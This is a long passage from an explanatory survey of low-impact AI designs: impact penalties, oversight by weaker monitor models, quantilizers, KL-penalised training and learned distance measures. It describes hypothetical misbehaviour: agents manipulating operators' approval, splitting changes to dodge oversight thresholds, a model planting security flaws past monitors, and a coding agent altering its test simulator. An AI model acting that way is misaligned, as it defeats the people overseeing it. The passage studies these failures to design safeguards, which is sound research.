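The researchers would not let the agent strictly minimise any of these measures either, because the designers may have forgotten something that matters. Instead, the agent picks from its candidate actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × loss), where the loss is the safety measure's score and β sets how strongly the agent prefers low scores. With β = 3, an action with a loss of 0 is about 20 times as likely as one with a loss of 1. This protects against errors in the measure, but when the measure is right, an agent choosing between these two actions still takes the worse one about once in 21 choices. Some actions, such as deleting the archive, would do unacceptable harm even if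 taken only once, so the designer would need to exclude them before the random choice. The researchers suggest filtering out actions with a high loss.

SatisfIA also assumes that programmers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the world model. This excludes agents that consist of one large neural network trained to act.

### Power gained in order to change nothing

A strong preference for small distances can be dangerous in itself. In 2012, Yudkowsky objected that Armstrong's AI would use nanotechnology to hold the world to its expected course. His objection applied to the penalty itself as well as to the coarse measurements. An AI with a huge penalty on the state of the world has reason to use anything that helps it control the world, so he thought the penalty would produce an AI that exerts a great deal of power. Giving some measurements more weight than others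 wouldn't fix this.

Arbital calls this problem *stasis incentives*. In its examples, an AI edits its programmers so that they do what they would have done if the AI had stayed idle, or spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies in its expected state. Another AI, asked to paint cars, hides machines in the paint that build a weather-control system. The system stops the AI's next task from disturbing the weather again, though it doesn't undo the disturbance from painting. The same preference would spoil an experiment with a low-impact AI, because whatever the researchers learned from it would be a departure from the reference future.

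Such plans reduce the total distance only if building the means of control counts for less than the disturbance it prevents. Suppose that painting the cars has a distance of 10, that the disturbed weather adds 8, and that a control system could prevent the disturbance. If building the system adds 3, the total falls from 18 to 13, so an agent that minimises distance builds it. If building it adds 100, the total rises to 110, so the agent doesn't.

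The commenter who reminded Yudkowsky that the AI can always do nothing relied on the second case. That reply is correct only if doing nothing has a small penalty and the measure counts a world full of control machinery as a large change. It also seems right, as a matter of definition, that a measure which rewards an AI for gaining power isn't a measure of impact. AUP is designed to satisfy this definition by penalising gains in the agent's own abilities, but the agent may be able to give those abilities to a helper.

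Yudkowsky also asked whether the commenter's proposal, a sealed box with a penalty covering only the next hour, was anything more than an AI that cares about nothing after that hour, is allowed to output only a few bits, and has the rest of its computer blown up afterwards. The commenter agreed that it was just a formal version of "stay in the box" and defended it only against the objection that chaos would make it fail. The AI might still send out helpers that wait an hour before taking over the world, although it would be hard to do this without any predictable effect outside the box during that hour.

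The choice of rule also affects the agent's incentive to control the weather, a point missing from the exchange. With a distance budget of 20, the painting agent is already within the limit at 18, so it gains nothing by controlling the weather. With a budget of 15, it can paint the cars only if it builds the control system first. A tight budget can therefore make an agent more intrusive than a loose one, so the designer has to set the budget high enough to allow for the disturbances that any ordinary way of doing the task would cause.

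An agent with a loose distance budget still uses it to make success more certain. A designer could limit both success rate and distance, for example by accepting any policy with a success rate between 95 and 97 percent and a distance below 20. The agent would then have no reason to improve either number. It would still need some way to choose among the policies that qualify, and the safety of each one would depend on how good the distance function is.

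### Pink cars that people may notice

People who ask an AI to paint all cars pink want the owners to notice, and presumably want whatever benefit led them to ask. They don't want the AI to offset the change by blurring people's vision so that nobody notices. A single budget can't distinguish the effects they want from those they don't. If the distance counts the people whose day goes differently, and a million owners are startled, the budget has to be at least a million. If the designer sets it at 1.1 million to allow for uncertainty, it also allows a plan that harms 100,000 bystanders.

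Exempting every consequence of the completed task doesn't help, because it also exempts the spread of the self-replicating paint. People can immediately tell the two consequences apart, but only by using the values that a low-impact approach was meant to avoid relying on.

The alternative is to allow only the effects that most ways of painting a car would have. Arbital raises the question of whether "most" can be defined rigorously, which is doubtful because the result depends on what we count. Nearly all the products in a shop are harmless, but among possible molecular designs, there may be far more kinds of replicating paint than of ordinary paint. Weighting each method by how often people use it makes harmless methods the majority again, but the measure is then of little use for a task that nobody has done before.

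Some allowed consequences are also enormous. In another of Arbital's cases, people use a low-impact AI for one decisive action that reduces the chance that another AI will destroy humanity. If the action works, it changes the future of many galaxies. If the measure counts that change in full, it may already be at its maximum, and then careful and reckless ways of carrying out the action get the same score. The AI would also have a reason to choose the way that is least likely to work.

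For a single task, people could write down the consequences they accept. Arbital's list for a cancer cure includes patients who notice that they feel healthier and a larger population that uses more resources. The AI would then minimise all other consequences. This may be practical where a task has only a few good consequences that matter. However, the AI's measured impact falls whenever the list gets longer, so the AI would have a reason to persuade its programmers to add items, or to look for harmful side effects that they would approve by mistake. Arbital says that the designers would have to remove this preference, but doesn't explain how.

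### Calibrated Collective Oversight

People, or other AI systems, can often recognise a bad action even if they can't define one in advance. William Overman and Mohsen Bayati rely on this in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, using several weaker models to judge a stronger model's proposed actions. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, follows the weighted-distance rule but adjusts the weight automatically.

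At each step, the main agent gives every available action a a score U(s, a) in the current situation s. One of the actions, a₀, is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. Each overseer i also scores the actions, and the penalty is the total difference from its scores for the default:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λₜΔ(s, a). The overseers don't need to agree on what is good, because any difference from the default raises the penalty. The penalty therefore also applies to actions they all consider better than the default.

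After the action, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing bad happened. The user chooses an acceptable average loss α, and the weight changes by

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a complete failure raises λ by 0.095 and each safe step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 safe steps to undo the effect of one failure, so the system settles at about one failure in 20 steps.

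The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After T steps, λ has risen by η times the difference between the total loss and αT. There is also some level λ̄ at which the penalty outweighs any advantage, so the system always takes the default. The default causes no loss, so λ falls again and can never exceed λ̄ + η. The average loss is therefore at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

Suppose λ starts at 0 and λ̄ is 1. With the same α and η as before, the number of failures can exceed the target by at most 11. That permits 16 failures in the first 100 steps, but only 511 in the first 10,000.

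The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose, provided that the numbers of situations and actions are finite, a harmless default is always available, and the system learns the loss after every step. If this feedback has random errors or a limited delay, the bound is weaker but still holds. For each action other than the default, at least one overseer must also give a score different from the default's. If every overseer gives the same score to deleting the archive and doing nothing, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will protect the archive.

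Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of unethical behaviour. The main agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the option with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps each in the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

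| Method | Violation rate | Highest λ | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets, and the weight rose higher when the target was stricter. At a target of 15 percent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, and the agent earned about as much reward as it did without a penalty. The paper describes this as halving the violations, but the fall is closer to two fifths. The agent earned less reward at the stricter targets, though rewards varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain. In a separate code-editing test, a stronger model deliberately planted security flaws, and the method also kept the rate at which they got through close to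 the chosen target.

In the games, separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations for each option, so the system had the immediate feedback that the guarantee requires. A department, however, may not notice for years that an archive is gone. The larger limitation, which Overman and Bayati acknowledge, is that the method controls the long-run rate of violations, which makes it less suitable for very rare catastrophes. A 5 percent target is reasonable for sending rude emails but not for losing irreplaceable archives, and the method becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

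### When the agent should ask

For changes that nobody can afford even once, the agent has to stop before it acts. A distance can serve as the trigger. The designer chooses a radius R, and the agent looks for the nearest future in which the task is done:

if min d(o, r) over all o in G is at most R, act; otherwise, ask a person or refuse

Suppose the radius in the server example is 100. If the department requires a 99 percent chance of success, the nearest acceptable plan is F, at a distance of 50, and the agent carries it out. If the department requires 99.9 percent, the nearest acceptable plan is G, at a distance of 400. That is outside the radius, so the agent reports that it would have to stop every program on the machine, and the department will probably decide that 99 percent is enough. Making the two strawberries would be outside any sensible radius, so a person would have to approve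 the method.

A local distance is enough for this if it correctly identifies every future that should lie beyond R, but the agent will tend to find plans that the measure wrongly places within R. According to Arbital, this should be expected of any imperfect measure, because the best remaining plan is often a harmful one that the measure doesn't count as an impact. The agent could also split a change of 400 into ten steps of 40, none of which would trigger a question, so the distance has to cover the whole plan and anything the agent has already done for the same task. Refusing is safe only when stopping is safe, so an agent driving a car around a bend could not safely refuse.

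The radius determines how much work there is for the people answering the agent's questions. If an agent asks 300 questions a day and each takes a minute to answer properly, somebody spends five hours a day on them and will soon approve most without reading them. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* names two problems with asking the user: deciding what to ask about first and not manipulating the answer. An agent that wants approval can manipulate the answer even with a true description, such as calling plan B "removing one old file".

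Instead of asking a single question, the agent could give the operators the list of large effects that Arbital suggests. This is safe only if the list includes every effect that people would consider large. The measure would then have to rank both startled car owners and replicating paint near the top, but it would no longer have to separate them.

Whether an operator notices a deletion can depend on the distance measure used to sort the list. Suppose a plan deletes the caches and the archive, and the agent lists the deleted files by size, largest first. If the archive is smaller than most of the 40,000 cache files, an operator who reads only the first 20 lines won't see it. If the agent instead starts with the files it can't restore, the archive will be at the top.

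## Staying close to typical behaviour instead of typical outcomes

Every design so far needs a way to measure the distance between futures. A designer can avoid this by comparing what the agent does with what a trusted person would do. The designer then doesn't have to decide how many deleted cache files count as much as one deleted archive, because it is enough to know that administrators almost never delete archives.

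This approach needs a *trusted policy*, an estimate of how likely such a person is to take each action in each situation. The estimate could come from records of people's work or from a model that imitates them. An agent that only copied the trusted policy would be no more useful than the person, so the designer has to let it depart slightly from that policy to do its task better.

### Quantilizers

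Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one way to do this in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A *quantilizer*, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, chooses at random from the top few percent of the actions in a trusted distribution. With γ for the trusted policy and *q* for the fraction to keep, the agent follows three steps:

1. List the actions that the trusted person might take, with their probabilities under γ.
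2. Rank them by how well they should serve the task, and keep the best ones until their probabilities add up to *q*.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

The table applies this to the department's server, with invented figures for the administrator's habits. Plan B ranks high because the archive is larger than 100 GB and no running program locks it.

| Plan | Chance of success | Administrator | Quantilizer, q = 10% | Quantilizer, q = 1% |
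|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask colleagues to delete old files | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| A: delete the caches | 95% | 35% | 50% | 0 |
| F: also block uploads | 99% | 4.99% | 49.9% | 99% |
| B: delete the archive | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| H: also divert emergency power | 99.99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximiser would choose plan H. The quantilizer never does, because no administrator would.

In the closed-form definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), each action above the cut-off has its probability divided by *q*, and an action on the cut-off gets less. So if P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action *a*, then P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that the action does, which can be anything from zero upwards. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

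Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the trusted person's. If the administrator's expected harm is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 1 percent, the bound is 1 in 100. The example in the table reaches this bound exactly, because the harmful plan is among those the agent keeps. The main advantage over a distance is that the bound holds without anyone having to write down c. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more.

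The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. An agent that frees space every week and loses an archive one time in 100 will lose one about every two years. Lowering *q* from 10 to 1 percent raises the average chance of success only from 97 to 99 percent, but makes the risk to the archive ten times as high.

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor 1/*q* multiplies with each choice. If an agent makes ten choices with a *q* of 10 percent, some sequences of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under γ. The designer can apply the method to whole plans instead, but then needs to know how likely the trusted person is to carry out each plan.

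An agent that accepts any good enough plan might also build a maximiser to do the work. A quantilizer avoids this as long as such delegation is what MIRI calls "bizarre" under the base distribution γ. That protection weakens once administrators routinely delegate jobs to other AI agents.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, while an agent that optimises as hard as it can may end up choosing only from bad apples. The paper then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But developers of language models do have something like a trusted distribution.

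### Keeping a language model near its base

A language model starts out as a *base model*, which developers train to predict text that people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to earn a high reward, less a penalty for its KL divergence from the base. With π₀ for the base model and R(y) for the reward of answer *y*, the training aims to

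maximise E[R(y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

This is the weighted-distance rule, applied to the probabilities of actions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Changing the probability of any answer slightly must not improve the objective, and the probabilities must add up to 1. For some constant k, this requires

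R(y) − β × (ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + k = 0

for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior belief about good text, which the reward updates like evidence. An answer that the base model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

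Suppose the server agent follows this formula, with the administrator's habits as π₀ and the chance of success as the reward. It deletes the archive in 0.4 percent of cases when β = 0.01 and in 94 percent when β = 0.001. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so a mistaken score can never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under π₀. Under the KL penalty, the size of the score also matters, so no fixed factor limits how much a mistaken score can raise an action's probability.

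A quantilizer with a *q* of 1 percent also has a small KL divergence from the trusted policy, at most ln 100, or about 4.6 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). The reverse doesn't hold, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still make a rare action far more likely.

### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. In its model, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values remain comparatively common.

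Suppose that under the base model the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/t³. A new policy obtains rewards above 1,000 in 1 percent of cases and otherwise behaves like the base. Its average reward rises by more than 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead obtains rewards above a million in one case out of 100,000, the average again rises by more than 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. A policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence by obtaining larger rewards in fewer cases. If these extreme rewards are errors, people gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

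The trick doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above *t* is e⁻ᵗ, both policies have a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit too.

They also consider an agent that picks at random among answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer with a small *q* does. Under somewhat stricter conditions, heavy-tailed errors again leave the true value no better than the base model's average as the threshold rises. The bound of 1/q still limits the harm, but the agent accepts that risk without gaining any true value over the base model.

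To see which case applies in practice, they used two open reward models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward string they found in 1 percent of cases would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. This kind of failure therefore seems unlikely for these two models, although nobody can search every string.

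The independence assumption is less secure. Gao and others found in earlier experiments that true quality falls when training pushes a reward too far, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the errors depend on quality. They give an example in which only answers of middling quality have errors. The highest rewards then go to middling answers with large errors, even though the tails are light.

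A bounded reward, such as the server agent's chance of success, rules out heavy tails, but it isn't always suitable. If the designer bounds the reward of an agent that trades stocks, all losses past the bound count the same, so the agent has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

### An imitator in a new situation

A base model only approximates the people whose text it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can undo the protection of staying close to the model, even when those people are entirely trustworthy.

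Suppose the administrator never deletes archives, but the imitator is uncertain and gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that deletes archives with the same probability has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the administrator. Training keeps the administrator's behaviour close to the imitator's, but an agent close to the imitator can still be far from the administrator.

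Their main theorem concerns situations the imitator has never seen. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every program that could describe the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each program has a variant that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues the maximum reward. The records fit both equally well, because the event has never happened. If the variant is 50 bits longer, the imitator must give it at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times the original's weight. So an agent can wait for the event and then pursue the maximum reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator to at most 50 bits, or about 35 nats. For the server agent, the event could be the first day the department has no administrator.

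The KL divergence does not depend on how the person would have acted or on how long the agent continues afterwards. More training data hardly helps. It makes some events familiar, so the simplest event that is still new takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows extraordinarily slowly. Total variation is an even worse constraint than KL, because under it the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the trusted policy is a perfect copy of the person.

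The researchers looked for a similar effect in a chat between a teacher and a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was the base model for the teacher. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies positive, as scored from 0 to 1 by another model. They first tried a fixed KL penalty, but it either had no effect or kept the teacher from learning anything, so they instead capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per chat.

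With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which count as neutral and earn 0.5. The teacher used most of the budget on its first few silences. After that, the base model also assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. A language model acting as judge preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat version in 89 percent of comparisons, and to the 10-nat version in 85 percent.

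A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the model would do only once in 22,026 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent's behaviour probably diverged more from real people's than from the model's. When they lengthened the chat without raising the budget, the agent was silent at least as often as before, although the divergence per token fell. They conclude that developers should limit the total divergence.

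The experiment supports only part of the theory. It produced a bad teacher but no catastrophe. Silence is a simple behaviour, but not because it maximises reward, and the ideal imitator in the theorem is far beyond any real system.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps all sufficiently plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The rest of the time, it asks for help. Suppose one model assigns a 90 percent probability to the administrator deleting the caches and 10 percent to renting a disk, and another assigns 70 and 30. The imitator then deletes the caches 70 percent of the time, rents a disk 10 percent of the time and asks for help the other 20 percent. If a correct model of the person is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within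 that budget of the person. The imitator asks for help less and less often over time, but nobody yet knows a practical way to compute the imitator.

### Small changes in behaviour with large effects

Even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy, similar actions can have very different results. On the server, the command that deletes the archive may differ from the one that deletes the caches by a single folder name. If the trusted policy would choose the archive folder one time in 10,000, an agent that is certain to choose it departs from the trusted policy by 9.2 nats. An agent that is certain to write its log in French, which the trusted policy would do one time in a million, departs by 13.8 nats and does no harm.

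Small departures can also accumulate. Suppose the trusted policy turns a dial up or down by one notch with equal probability. After 1,000 moves, the dial is usually within about 60 notches of its starting point. If an agent turns it up in 55 percent of moves, each move adds only 0.005 nats of divergence, but the dial ends up about 100 notches higher on average.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports an example from a simulator of patients with diabetes, in which the agent's reward overemphasised the cost of insulin. A policy whose actions stayed close to the trusted ones gave only slightly less insulin, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

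They therefore compare how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, its *occupancy measure* μ. In place of KL they recommend the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the trusted policy's occupancy measure μ₀:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

If a situation used to occur one time in 10,000 and a policy makes it certain, the KL divergence is 9.2 and χ² is 9,999. A χ² penalty would also stop the policy that obtained rewards above 1,000, because its χ² is about 100,000.

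The choice of χ² comes from a theorem. Let *r* be the correlation between the measured and the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy visits. If both gains are in units of their standard deviation under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With a correlation of 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the trusted one. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

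They compared the penalties in several simulations. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
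| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent exploited its reward. In the traffic simulation, which rewarded average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could move freely. Penalising departures in visited states helped most in the glucose task and made little difference in the traffic task. As in the gridworld experiments, the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method.

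They also tested a chatbot, where comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states because the training treats each reply as one action with no later consequences. The chatbot scored 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the trusted policy and 9.16 without a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two comparisons to differ once language models used tools over many steps, as they now do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their definition of a correlated reward.

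Comparing visited states is less simple than comparing actions. It again measures a distance between distributions over states of the world, with an ordinary operator as the reference, so the result depends on what a state includes. If a state includes only the free disk space, the agent can delete the archive and remain in typical states.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

All these limits exist because the objective is flawed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that designers can't simply write a better one. They consider objectives that score only outcomes and stay fixed while a very capable agent learns about the world.

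They define a catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with such a policy falls over and lies there, useless but doing little harm. An *uninformed objective* also lacks this information, but a superintelligent robot that optimises it will rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold set between the levels in these two cases. A catastrophe in this sense is much worse than the result of a useless machine, and causing one requires competence.

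In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer can correct any such flaw after finding it, but can't list them all in advance.

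The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(v‖w)

Here *v* is the safety threshold and *w* is slightly above the value of optimising an uninformed objective. The KL divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *w*. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the worlds a capable agent might face, that the agent can bring it about, and *p* is the largest of these chances. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify enough safe alternatives, roughly 1/*p* of them.

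With *v* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.01, the KL divergence is 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion choices. But that many bits would fit in a file of about 290 megabytes, so whether the requirement is impractical depends on the numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the objective might need millions or billions of outcomes, but these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

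The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so someone who learned that losing one archive is bad would learn nothing about losing another. A second version groups outcomes into clusters of equal value and assumes independence only between clusters. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* would remain tiny, because similar outcomes are about equally hard to attain.

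That argument looks doubtful for the futures that matter most to a low-impact agent. The cluster "the task is done and the world is otherwise much as usual" contains a huge number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. If people value these outcomes about equally, *p* is close to 1 and the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits. This doesn't prove that 2.3 bits would be enough, and someone would still have to define the cluster. The theorem also assumes that the designer's wishes are independent of what the agent can attain. If the present state of the world already reflects what people want, as Amodei and colleagues suggest, that assumption is wrong, and wrong in a way that favours staying near the present state.

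Marklund and colleagues also have an encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ choose at random among the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose its distribution over policies P to

maximise λ × (expected measured reward) − KL(P‖P₀)

No matter how few bits of information the designer can supply, some objective and some positive λ let the agent do better than any uninformed policy. This holds as long as some of these uninformed policies may turn out better than others in the real world. For a very small λ, the gain in true value is roughly λ times the covariance between the measured and the true value across these policies, so the gain is positive if the two values are positively correlated.

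The theorem doesn't determine how large the gain is or how to find λ, and too large a λ leads back to catastrophe. The theorem also relies on a starting point that is safe because it lacks knowledge. The base model of a language model was trained on a great deal of text about servers, including how to erase them, so staying near it doesn't offer the same safety.

Staying near familiar behaviour also limits what an agent can accomplish. For example, a trusted policy assigns practically zero probability to every method of copying a strawberry cell by cell. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It describes an alternative, myopic training, in which outcomes beyond a limited time horizon do not affect what the agent learns. It cites experiments by Farquhar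 and others in which this method, combined with feedback from an overseer, prevented language-model agents from exploiting their reward through multi-step plans. In the server example, the administrator would judge each command when the agent proposed it, and the agent would receive no reward for the free space that appeared at six o'clock.

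## Whether a simple similarity model is enough

A trusted policy is little help with a task that no trusted person can do, so a designer may still need a distance between futures. Writing one by hand means choosing features, weights or auxiliary goals, and the server example shows how easily those choices go wrong. The designer could perhaps have a computer learn the distance from data instead, or take it from the internal representation of a model trained for another purpose. Whether such a distance is good enough depends partly on *search pressure*, which is how many futures the agent compares and how strongly it favours the best score. A distance that ranks four plans correctly may fail when an agent uses it to search through billions.

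### The case against looking for a distance

In 2019, Grue_Slinky warned against the whole approach in *Distance Functions are Hard*, a post on an online forum for alignment research. The post describes three problems that would all seem easier with the right distance function.

One example is choosing the closest possible world in which Abraham Lincoln was not assassinated. He might have survived his wounds, the assassin might have missed, or someone might have discovered the plot the day before. Grue_Slinky sees no principled way to compare these worlds.

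Similarity also matters when deciding whether two programs are enough alike to count as the same decision-maker. Grue_Slinky and a few others spent a couple of hours in 2018 trying to define this kind of similarity. They translated programs into mathematical proofs, and counted two proofs as similar if small edits could turn one into the other while every version in between stayed valid. But someone can append a completely different one-line proof to a long one and then delete the long one a little at a time. Every edit is small and every version is valid, so the two proofs count as similar even though they have nothing in common.

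The last problem concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In a well-known case, tiny changes to the pixels of a panda photograph led a classifier to label it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. To prove that a classifier makes no such errors near a given picture, researchers need a formal definition of a small change. The difference in pixels is a poor definition, because a little noise can make a picture of a cat look like a dog even to people.

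Grue_Slinky calls this kind of move a "wrong-way reduction", since the new problem is no easier than the old one. The right distance probably depends on human values, so defining it raises the difficulty of alignment again. Grue_Slinky also skimmed the 700-plus-page *Encyclopedia of Distances*, which seemed to contain many obvious measures for things that already have a mathematical structure, but hardly any that made a vague idea clearer.

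A commenter replied that face recognition systems already learn a useful distance between pictures of faces, and that the three cases only show that "hardcoding is brittle". Grue_Slinky accepted that learned distances solve some problems in practice, and limited the claim to distances that someone has to specify in full. Another commenter thought the main point still held, because a good distance is not much easier to specify than a good objective.

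Face recognition is an easier case, though. Its developers can label two photographs as the same person or different people, and most people who walk past a camera aren't trying to fool it. Nobody has a comparable collection of labelled futures, and an agent that picks the future with the lowest measured distance can favour futures whose distance the model underestimates.

### Distance between embeddings

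An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from a picture, a text or some other description. With e(o) for the embedding of future *o*, the simplest learned distance is

d(o, r) = ‖e(o) − e(r)‖²

which adds up the squared differences between the two lists. This is a sum over features again, except that training has chosen the features and their scales. Nobody has to think of research archives or key files in advance. But the encoder keeps whatever its training task required, and that may have little to do with what people care about.

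*Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from world models that predict what a camera sees as it moves through a maze. Because the usual kind of encoder was trained to reproduce pixels, it gave similar embeddings to walls of the same colour in different parts of the maze. Over a long walk, the predicted path jumped between places that looked alike but weren't directly connected, and the model could then produce thousands of consecutive frames of a single-coloured wall. A comparison model that used the camera's true position and heading made almost no errors, which suggests that the fault was in the representation and not in the part that predicts movement.

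To fix this, they trained the encoder to place frames from the same stretch of a walk close together and frames from different walks far apart. In the larger maze, the error in reading the camera's position and heading from the embedding fell from 0.106 to 0.058. Predictions stayed accurate for much longer, but were still much worse than those made from true positions.

Different server states can also look identical. The administrator's monitoring page may show 100 GB free and every service running whether plan A deleted the caches or plan B deleted the archive. An encoder trained to reproduce that page would place the two futures close together.

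### Bisimulation metrics

A *bisimulation metric* compares states by the rewards that follow from them and ignores how the states look. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same immediate reward and lead, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. This test is all-or-nothing, so two servers with repair chances of 50 and 50.1 percent would count as different. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) replaces the test with distances that are zero only for bisimilar states and stay small after a slight change to one of those states.

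For an agent that follows a fixed policy, the distance satisfies

d(x, y) = |R(x) − R(y)| + γ × W(P(x), P(y))

R(x) is the reward in state x, P(x) is the distribution over the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, calculated using d itself as the distance between states. The definition is circular, but exactly one function satisfies it.

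Suppose the server is either up, with a reward of 1 per hour, or down, with a reward of 0. If it is up, it stays up for the next hour with a probability of 90 percent. If it is down, someone gets it running again within the hour with a probability of 50 percent. The two distributions differ by 40 percentage points, so W is 0.4 × d. With γ = 0.9, this gives

d = 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × d, so d = 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56

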